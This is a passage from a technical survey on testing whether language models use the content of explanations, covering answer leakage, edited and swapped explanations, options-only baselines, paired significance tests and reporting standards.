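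In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested a different remedy, further training on generated explanations. GPT-2 generated the explanations without being given the correct answer. For ECQA, BERT evaluated one option at a time, using an explanation for or against that option.

| Explanations in training | Explanations in testing | ECQA accuracy | e-SNLI accuracy |
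|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8% | 89.8% |
| Gold | Gold | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Gold | Generated | 25.3% | 84.4% |
| Gold, then generated | Generated | 46.0% | 86.6% |

Without the further training, BERT's ECQA accuracy with generated explanations is only about 5 points above guessing. The further training raises it by almost 21 points to 46.0%, well above the 33.8% baseline. However, that baseline is weak for BERT, which scored 56.7% in Rajani and colleagues' test of five-option CommonsenseQA questions. The two tests use different splits and training methods, but 46.0% is hardly evidence that generated explanations improve on a well-trained BERT. On e-SNLI, where the baseline is strong, the further training recovers only part of the loss.

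Kunz and colleagues conclude that the further training teaches BERT to distinguish reliable from unreliable information. It could also have taught BERT to give every explanation less weight. In a related test, BERT trained only on generated explanations scored 40.6% when tested with generated explanations and 52.2% with gold ones. Gold explanations would help any model that sometimes follows explanations, even if it can't tell which are reliable.

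Valid reasoning in the explanations evidently contributed little to BERT's accuracy. Kunz and colleagues trained a second version of GPT-2 to predict the label as well as write the explanation. They judged that only 10.7% of its ECQA explanations contained valid reasoning, compared with 28.5% for the first version. Yet after the further training, BERT scored 46.8% with the second version's explanations, slightly more than with the first version's. They suggest that even false statements may have added useful context.

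Kunz and colleagues also discuss why training on gold explanations and then using generated ones failed for them but worked on CoS-E. The contrast may rest on a misreading, since Rajani and colleagues say they also used generated explanations in training. That makes the CoS-E system closer to Kunz and colleagues' remedy than to the method that failed.

### Gold, generated and random explanations

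*Beyond Surface Alignment* makes a similar comparison on the task of classifying online posts into six categories of opioid use, such as "misuse", "recovery" and "not using". The explanations are passages that annotators selected from the posts. The work dates from 2026, but this experiment uses older models, T5-11B (a large version of T5) and DeBERTa (a successor to BERT).

| Explanation supplied in testing | T5-11B, expert labels | DeBERTa, expert labels | T5-11B, crowd labels | DeBERTa, crowd labels |
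|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model trained without explanations) | 71.4% | 67.6% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Gold | 76.6% | 73.8% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Generated | 70.3% | 70.3% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Random sentence from the post | 69.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% | 67.9% |

The models in the last three rows were all trained with gold explanations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* emphasises that generated explanations outperform random ones, which is a low standard for a model that has learned to rely on good explanations. Someone choosing a system would compare the generated row with the first row. In that comparison, generated explanations help DeBERTa and slightly harm T5-11B. The differences are small for test sets of 442 and 150 posts. T5-11B's loss on the expert labels is about five posts.

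Another T5-11B, trained to produce a label and an explanation together, generated the explanations. This could explain why only DeBERTa gained. Explanations from one T5-11B add little to what another T5-11B has already learned, but they may contain information that DeBERTa lacks. The two models could have scored identically with generated explanations because both mostly adopted the generator's label, though this could also be a coincidence or a reporting error.

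The gold passages can also reveal the label without mentioning it, because annotators choose the part of a post that justifies their label. Only 5.6% of the passages in the expert set and 8% in the crowd set contain a word that refers to the label. In one post, a person asks whether it is safe to mix oxycodone with a few drinks, then adds that they didn't do it. Two annotators chose different passages from this post, one to justify "misuse" and the other to justify "not using".

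### Keeping explanations out of the test

Hase and Bansal describe three ways to use explanations, based on a standard formula for learning a model's parameters $\theta$ from inputs $X$ and answers $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

An explanation can be part of the input $X$ or part of the target $Y$, which the model learns to produce. It can also shape the prior $p(\theta)$, for example by favouring models that give more weight to the words a person highlighted.

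These roles clarify what "explanations in training only" means. Rajani and colleagues used explanations as inputs and then removed them, so their BERT model could have come to depend on text that was missing from the test. Pruthi and colleagues used explanations as targets or to guide BERT's attention. Their student model, which learns to imitate a teacher's answers, receives the same kind of input in training and testing. If $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,E}$ the student trained with explanations and $f_S$ the student trained without them, the value of the explanations is

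$$A(f_{S,E}, f_T) - A(f_S, f_T),$$

where $A$ is the share of new examples on which student and teacher agree. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the key assumption behind this design: good explanations should help a student imitate the teacher better than bad ones or none.

To check that the design prevents copying, Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the first 10% of each film review if the teacher judged it positive and the next 10% if negative. A model that received these highlights in the test could score 100% from their position alone. When the researchers used the highlights only in training, to guide a BERT student's attention on 1,000 reviews, the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 91.5% to 82.8%.

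However, the design doesn't guarantee that a gain comes from the explanations' content. With a simpler student network and 4,000 reviews, accuracy was 71.1% without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 77.4% with the uninformative code. The code did better than four of the seven real explanation methods. The paper doesn't mark the gains from random highlights and the code as statistically significant, and they nearly disappeared with 8,000 reviews. But they show why training-only tests need a control with uninformative explanations.

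Real explanations helped most when training examples were scarce. In a question-answering task, annotators linked phrases in the question to phrases in a passage, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". The links raised the student model's F1 score by 8.4 points with 500 training examples and by 5.0 with 2,500. In a similar test with explanations from a model, the gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples, and there was no gain with 16,000. The student seems to have learned things from the explanations that it could otherwise learn from more examples.

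A test that provides explanations only during training can't measure whether a model can use an explanation of the question it is answering. Hong and Roth compared this design with one that gives a simulator the explanations at test time. For explanations that used a template to list influential words, the improvements under the two designs were weakly or negatively correlated.

Hase and Bansal propose another design that could be used in practice, in which the model searches explanations of past training questions and takes the most relevant ones as inputs for a new question. These explanations can't have been written with knowledge of the new question's answer. In an artificial task designed to test this method, it reached over 95% accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. It gave no improvement on e-SNLI or on two datasets about relations between words. Hase and Bansal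 also warn against letting a training question retrieve its own explanation, since this can leak the answer during training and give the model different information at test time.

### When learning to explain lowers accuracy

Models can also learn to write an explanation before each answer. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 on 18 tasks, with and without explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Llama 2 had to write its own explanations during testing.

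Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets but fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. To find out why it fell, the researchers replaced the explanations with meaningless markers of equal length. Accuracy returned to about its level with training on answers alone, so the drops were caused by the content of the explanations rather than the extra text.

They then examined 100 questions that the model got wrong after training with explanations but right after training on answers alone. In 57 cases the explanation was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it only repeated the question. Only two answers contradicted a sound explanation. In one example, the model had to classify the kind of answer called for by a question about a baseball player's position. It wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity" instead of the correct "human beings". The answers were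 mostly consistent with the explanations, which is a weakness if the model explains badly.

Explanations helped more on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fit a line to their results which, with an apparent sign error corrected, implies that explanations stop helping once a model trained on answers alone reaches about 84% accuracy. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points. Maths also differs from the other tasks because writing out intermediate steps does part of the calculation.

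Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether learning to write explanations makes models rely less on misleading cues. In natural language inference, for example, the word "sleeping" often signals a contradiction. The "hard" test examples were those where following such cues gives the wrong label. The models wrote their explanations after their answers, so any effect on the answers had to come from training.

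The benefit again depended on the amount of training data. A small version of the language model BART gained 1.4 points on the hard examples after training on 1,000 examples, but lost 4.5 after training on 10,000. Larger versions of BART generally benefited more. On CommonsenseQA, the effects on hard questions were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

As a control, Ross and colleagues trained a larger BART on 1,000 inference examples with the explanations shuffled between them. Real explanations raised accuracy on the hard examples by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5, with a large margin of error. The match between explanation and example seems to matter. But shuffling, like other swaps between labels, also separates each label from its typical wording, so the model may have learned from that wording.

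They also compared different parts of the ECQA explanations, again with 1,000 training questions. Learning to explain why the correct option is right raised the larger BART's accuracy by 2.2 points, from 48.3%. Learning to explain why the other options are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, although these explanations give away the answer when a model receives them in an oracle test. Shortening them didn't remove the loss.

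## An evaluation that separates use of content from surface features

A dataset of questions with gold explanations supplies most of what a controlled test needs. The researcher keeps each question and its options fixed, changes the accompanying text, and records how the answers change. In an invented example, a steel cup and a foam cup hold equally hot tea, and the model has to say which cup feels hotter to the hand. The options are "the steel cup", "the foam cup", "both the same" and "neither".

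| What the model sees besides the options | Example of the added text | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Chance | How far the options give away the answer |
| Question | None | Options only | What the question adds (this score is the baseline) |
| Gold explanation | "Steel conducts heat faster than foam, so the steel cup feels hotter." | Options only | How far the explanation gives away the answer by itself |
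| Question and gold explanation | The same | Question | The total gain in the oracle setting |
| Question and explanation with the answer removed | "Steel conducts heat faster than foam." | Question | The gain that survives removal of the answer |
| Question and empty restatement | "The steel cup feels hotter to the hand." | Question | The gain from reading the answer without a reason |
| Question and swapped explanation | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." | Question | The effect of having extra text at all |
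| Question and explanation for a wrong option | "Foam traps heat, so the foam cup feels hotter." | Question | How often the model follows a bad reason |

"Steel conducts heat faster than foam" works well as an edited explanation because the reader still needs the question to choose an answer. If the question asked which cup keeps tea hot for longer, the same fact would support "the foam cup". Many edited explanations will give away the answer without the question, so the researcher should also test the model on the edited text with the question removed.

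A judge model can screen the edits beforehand. The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* checks maths hints for stated answers and is instructed not to solve the problem. For multiple-choice questions, it is more useful to instruct the judge to try hard to pick an option from the edited text, because it will then also catch answers revealed by near-synonyms or elimination.

Facts written by someone who hasn't seen the question don't need editing. Kim and colleagues supplied such facts, and gave the same ones to every new question built from the same source question. Facts shared by several questions are less likely to single out the answer to one of them.

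### What different models would do

The next table describes four simplified models. "Baseline" means the accuracy with the question alone.

| Condition | Uses content | Matches words | Follows whatever it is told | Ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | High where the text settles the answer | High | High | Same as options only |
| Gold explanation | Rises | Rises | Rises | Baseline |
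| Answer removed | Rises | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Empty restatement | Baseline | Near 100% | Near 100% | Baseline |
| Swapped explanation | Baseline | Baseline, or lower if the text shares a word with a wrong option | Baseline | Baseline |
| Explanation for a wrong option | Baseline, or lower if the model misses the error | Picks the wrong option | Picks the wrong option | Baseline |

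Real models will be mixtures of these types. A model that can use the reasons in an explanation may also adopt an answer stated without reasons, especially if every explanation in its training data was correct. A large gain from empty restatements therefore doesn't show that the model can't use reasons. Removing the answer is the only change that leaves the content user above its baseline and the other three at theirs, so the test depends mainly on how well the answer is removed.

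A model that matches words and a model that follows assertions behave almost the same here. To separate them, the researcher can write explanations that support a wrong option but mention the correct option more often, such as "The steel cup is heavier and the steel cup is shinier, but the foam cup feels hotter." A model that counts matching words picks steel, while one that follows assertions picks foam.

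A model that stays at its baseline in every condition may already have learned that steel conducts heat, so the researcher should also look separately at the questions it repeatedly gets wrong without an explanation.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

All numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 four-option questions under each condition. Without the question, it gets 360 right from the options alone, 810 with the gold explanation, and 440 with the edited explanation. The table shows its results with the question.

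| Text supplied with the question | Correct | Wrong at baseline, now right | Right at baseline, now wrong | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 620 | | | |
| Gold explanation | 870 | 270 | 20 | +25.0 (22.0 to 28.0) |
| Empty restatement | 830 | 245 | 35 | +21.0 (18.0 to 24.0) |
| Answer removed | 740 | 165 | 45 | +12.0 (9.3 to 14.7) |
| Swapped explanation | 610 | 45 | 55 | −1.0 (−3.0 to 1.0) |
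| Explanation for a wrong option | 430 | 20 | 210 | −19.0 (−21.7 to −16.3) |

The total gain is 25 points. The empty restatement reproduces 21 points of it, and 12 points survive when the answer is gone.

The intervals use the fact that the same questions appear in every condition. Let $b$ be the number of answers that change from wrong to right, $c$ the number that change from right to wrong, and $n$ the number of questions. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

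$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For the edited explanation, the standard error is 1.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a margin of 4.1 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two methods on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired method typically needed fewer than half as many questions to detect the same difference.

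The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's, which ignores questions whose result didn't change. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the version with a small correction for whole-number counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The edited explanation scores $119^2/210 = 67.4$, well above that, while the swapped explanation scores 0.81. An exact calculation is safer when few answers change, and *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses one when there are fewer than 25 changes. Testing five conditions against the baseline also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The simplest remedy, used in *C2-Faith* (2026), is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 5% to 1%.

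A non-significant result for swapped explanations doesn't prove that extra text has no effect. The researcher should decide before the test how large an effect would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance and compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the limits were ±4 points, the interval for swapped explanations (−3.0 to 1.0) would fall within them.

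#### Why the parts don't add up

The empty restatement gains 21 points and the edited explanation gains 12, for a sum of 33, but the whole explanation gains only 25. The two gains can't be separate shares of the total, because the restatement and the edited explanation correct some of the same answers. The restatement corrects 245 wrong answers and the edited explanation corrects 165, which adds up to 410. The model originally got only 380 questions wrong, so at least 30 must be corrected by both.

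For the same reason, how much the reasons help depends on what the model already has. Adding them to the question gains 12 points, but the gold explanation scores only 4 points higher than the empty restatement, which also gives the model the answer. Neither number is the single correct measure of the reasons' contribution. Reporting that "84% of the gain is leakage" (21 divided by 25) would wrongly imply that only 16% could come from anything else.

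The separate gains from an assertion and a fact can also sum to less than the gain from giving both together. A model might not use an assertion given without support and might fail to apply a fact given alone, yet answer correctly when it gets both. The two separate gains would then be close to zero.

#### How much of the 12 points is use of content?

Some edited explanations still reveal the answer. The model picked the right option from the edited text alone on 440 questions, so we should look separately at the 560 where it didn't. Suppose that on those 560 it answers 310 correctly from the question alone and 380 from the question and the edited text together, because adding the text corrects 95 wrong answers and makes 25 right ones wrong. The gain is 12.5 percentage points, with an interval from 8.8 to 16.2.

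This is the best evidence in the example that the model uses content. The model couldn't answer these questions from the text alone, but giving it the text along with the question added 70 correct answers, or 7 points on the full set. The edited text adds another 50 correct answers on the other 440 questions, but some or all of those could come from remaining leakage.

The sorting is imperfect because a model can guess correctly when the text is useless or miss an obvious clue. Running the explanation-only condition several times would make the sorting more reliable. The edited text might work by cueing information already stored in the model, as scrambled text may do. This test therefore doesn't prove that the model follows the argument step by step.

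#### Reading the wrong-option results

Accuracy falls from 62% to 43% when the explanation supports a wrong option. Suppose the model picks that option on 470 of 1,000 questions, up from 130 at baseline. That option then accounts for 82% of its 570 wrong answers, so the explanation misled the model rather than just confusing it. The same model uses the explanation's content on some questions and follows bad reasons on others.

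Researchers should be careful about inferring why a model chose an option from the choice alone. According to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, a study of 27 models, a model's wrong option often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. A model might choose "the foam cup" because it accepted that foam traps heat, because it saw the words, or because it misread the question as asking which tea stays hot. Repeating the test with only "The foam cup feels hotter" would show whether the false reason had any additional effect.

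### Why chance is the wrong floor

In the invented example, the model scores 36% from the options without any text and 44% from the edited explanation alone, so the explanation adds 8 points. A researcher who used chance as the floor, which is 25% with four options, would conclude that it adds 19.

Models can learn to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small open model Qwen3-4B to do this, then tested it on new items.

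| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

The model does slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that wrong options written by models are easier to tell apart from correct ones. Adding options doesn't necessarily lower the score a model can get from the options alone, although it does lower the score from random guessing.

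Current models can beat chance from the answer options alone without special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the options, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. In a larger comparison, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found that every reasoning model beat every non-reasoning model at this task. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above guessing.

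These scores come only partly from shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues read the reasoning written by three models and found that the models often tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the attempts that ended in a correct answer and 9% of those that ended in a wrong one. At other times a model used a shortcut. For a question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) belong in a kitchen. The shortcut stopped working when the researchers replaced the correct option with another kitchen item.

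A model could also reconstruct the question in the explanation-only condition, and more easily, because explanations repeat much of the question. For example, it can reconstruct almost the whole question from "Steel conducts heat faster than foam, so the steel cup feels hotter". High explanation-only accuracy therefore shows that the explanation and options are enough to find the answer, but not that the model found it without reasoning.

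The floor also has to come from a model with the same training. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training on the task, but 23% without that training. If a researcher trains a model to answer from explanations but only prompts one to answer from options, the difference between the two scores will partly reflect the training. Neither figure proves that a model relies on the options when it also has the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge.

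Withholding the options is one way to reduce the problem. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer and using a second model to check whether it matches the correct one. In an explanation test, this would stop the model from matching words in the text to words in the options, but the model could still copy an answer stated in the explanation, so the edited and restated versions would still be necessary.

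### Choices that can spoil the comparison

**Unfamiliar input.** T5's results on CommonsenseQA showed that a model trained only on questions can do worse when it is also given an explanation. Explanation-only tests have the same problem, since few models have been trained to answer without the question. Prompted models are more flexible, but the researcher should still use the same layout and instructions in every condition. Worked examples in the prompt can also make the model rely more on explanations if the explanations in those examples are always right.

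Testing one fixed model in every condition shows whether that particular system uses the content of explanations. Training a separate model for each condition is also a reasonable experiment, but it measures how much a model can learn to extract from each kind of text. For instance, a model trained on empty restatements will learn to copy the answer, even if a model trained on ordinary explanations wouldn't. Retrained models also vary between training runs, and the confidence intervals above don't include that variation, so each condition needs several runs.

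An empty restatement repeats most of the question, and repetition alone can improve scores. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested models from early 2025 with the whole prompt printed twice. Scores improved significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly, though the benefit mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Printing the question twice without an answer would show whether repetition accounts for any of the restatement's 21 points.

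Leviathan and colleagues found that padding the prompt with full stops didn't help, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that meaningless text can help with some tasks. On one arithmetic task, placing a sequence of 50 counting symbols between the question and the answer raised a Kimi model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Placing the symbols before the question had no effect. Swapped explanations should therefore match the originals in length and position.

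**Option order.** A model may favour an option because of its position. If the researcher reshuffles the options between conditions, some answers will change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Each question should have the same option order, or the same set of several orders, in every condition. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) finds that accuracy and sensitivity to order diverge, so a model with a high average score may still change its answers when the options are reordered. Explanations that refer to options by letter also need updating after every shuffle.

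**High baselines.** Ceiling effects are now common. Nearly all the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested scored above 90% when they could reason with the options in view. *HyperLogic* (2026) compared three leading models on seven existing reasoning benchmarks, and their scores were within three points of each other on five of them. A model could show a small gain on such a benchmark whether it ignored the explanation, understood part of it, or understood it perfectly.

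If researchers respond to a high baseline by testing only the questions a model got wrong in a single run, accuracy can appear to rise even when the explanations don't help. Suppose a model always answers 480 of 1,000 questions correctly, never answers 200 correctly, and gets the other 320 right half the time. In one run, it will fail about 360 questions: the 200 it never gets right and about 160 of the 320 it sometimes does. If the researchers rerun those 360 with no explanation, the model will get about 80 right, and accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to 22%.

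Selecting questions that the model fails three times in a row would help, but it would leave about 240 questions, and a fourth run would still get 20 of them right (8%). The evaluation should compare new runs with and without explanations on the selected questions, because both will contain the same number of lucky answers.

Kim and colleagues kept a new question only if GPT-5-nano answered it incorrectly in a single run. They acknowledge that this may favour questions that exploit that model's weaknesses, and suggest repeated runs and more than one screening model. The effect on their results is probably smaller than in the example above, because they evaluated models other than GPT-5-nano.

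Questions that share a passage, a lecture or a source fact carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro ranking. Four pairs were too close to separate reliably when he treated the questions as independent, and six were too close when he grouped them by subject. Repeated answers to the same question should also be grouped. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for grouping can be more than three times as large as those that don't. For an explanation test, it is enough to compute the interval by resampling whole groups of related questions, with all of their conditions and repeated answers.

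**Too few questions.** A test has to be large enough to find the effect it looks for. Kotawala gives the smallest difference that a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level:

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the change per question, counting a corrected answer as 1, a spoiled answer as −1 and no change as 0. For the edited explanations in the worked example, $\sigma_D$ is 0.44. With 1,000 questions the test can detect a gain of about 4 points, and with 200 questions about 9. With only 59, the number of informative CoS-E explanations that Sun and colleagues found not to leak, it could detect nothing smaller than about 16 points.

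### A cheaper version with four conditions

Researchers who can't run everything should keep these four conditions:

1. the question alone;
2. the question with the gold explanation;
3. the question with the explanation after removal of the answer;
4. the edited explanation without the question.

This needs only one new text per question. In the worked example, it would give scores of 62%, 87%, 74% and 44%, and researchers could still separately analyze the 560 questions that the model couldn't answer from the edited text alone. If editing 1,000 explanations is too expensive, a random sample of 200 is enough to find a large effect. Choosing the 200 that are easiest to edit would bias the result, since the facts in those explanations are probably separate from the conclusions.

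The short version can't show how readily the model follows a false explanation, or whether any extra text would have helped. If there is money for a fifth condition, the swapped explanation is the one to add because it requires no new writing.

### What a paper should report

A test is valid if its score is good evidence of the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Its recommendations include defining the ability precisely, checking whether the answer format affects the score, and examining whether errors come from a lack of that ability or from something else.

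For an experiment with explanations, a paper should therefore state:

- **Who wrote each explanation and what they could see.** "Written by GPT-5.4 with the correct answer in view" is enough.
- **What the model received in training and in testing**, with the exact layout, and whether one model or several produced the scores.
- **The baseline and the options-only score** beside every explanation-only score.
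- **The number of answers corrected and spoiled** in each comparison, with an interval for the difference. Two accuracies alone don't allow a reader to calculate a paired test.
- **How the answer was removed**, how often the edited text still reveals it, and a random sample of the edits.
- **How the questions were selected**, and how often the model changes its answer when nothing in the prompt changes.

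Scores with gold explanations should also carry the label "Oracle: explanation written with the answer in view" in the row's name, not in a footnote. They should never be ranked with scores from systems that answered without such help. In the worked example, 62% is the score to compare with other systems, and the 87% belongs in a separate table.

The controls must use the same settings as the main result. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) usefully reports how GPT-5.5 does on its visual puzzles without the image. The model solves 2 of 85, compared with 9 of 85 in the main result. But the main result uses the highest reasoning effort, while the control uses none, and with no reasoning effort the model also solves 2 of 85 when it can see the image. Measuring how much of the main score depends on the image would require a control without the image at the highest effort.

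A claim that a model uses content is stronger if different tests support it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard requirements: measures of the same ability should agree, and they should be distinguishable from measures of other abilities. Here, models that gain most from edited explanations should also do well with invented facts, such as those about brellium and torvite. If both scores simply track baseline accuracy, they may measure general ability rather than the use of explanations.
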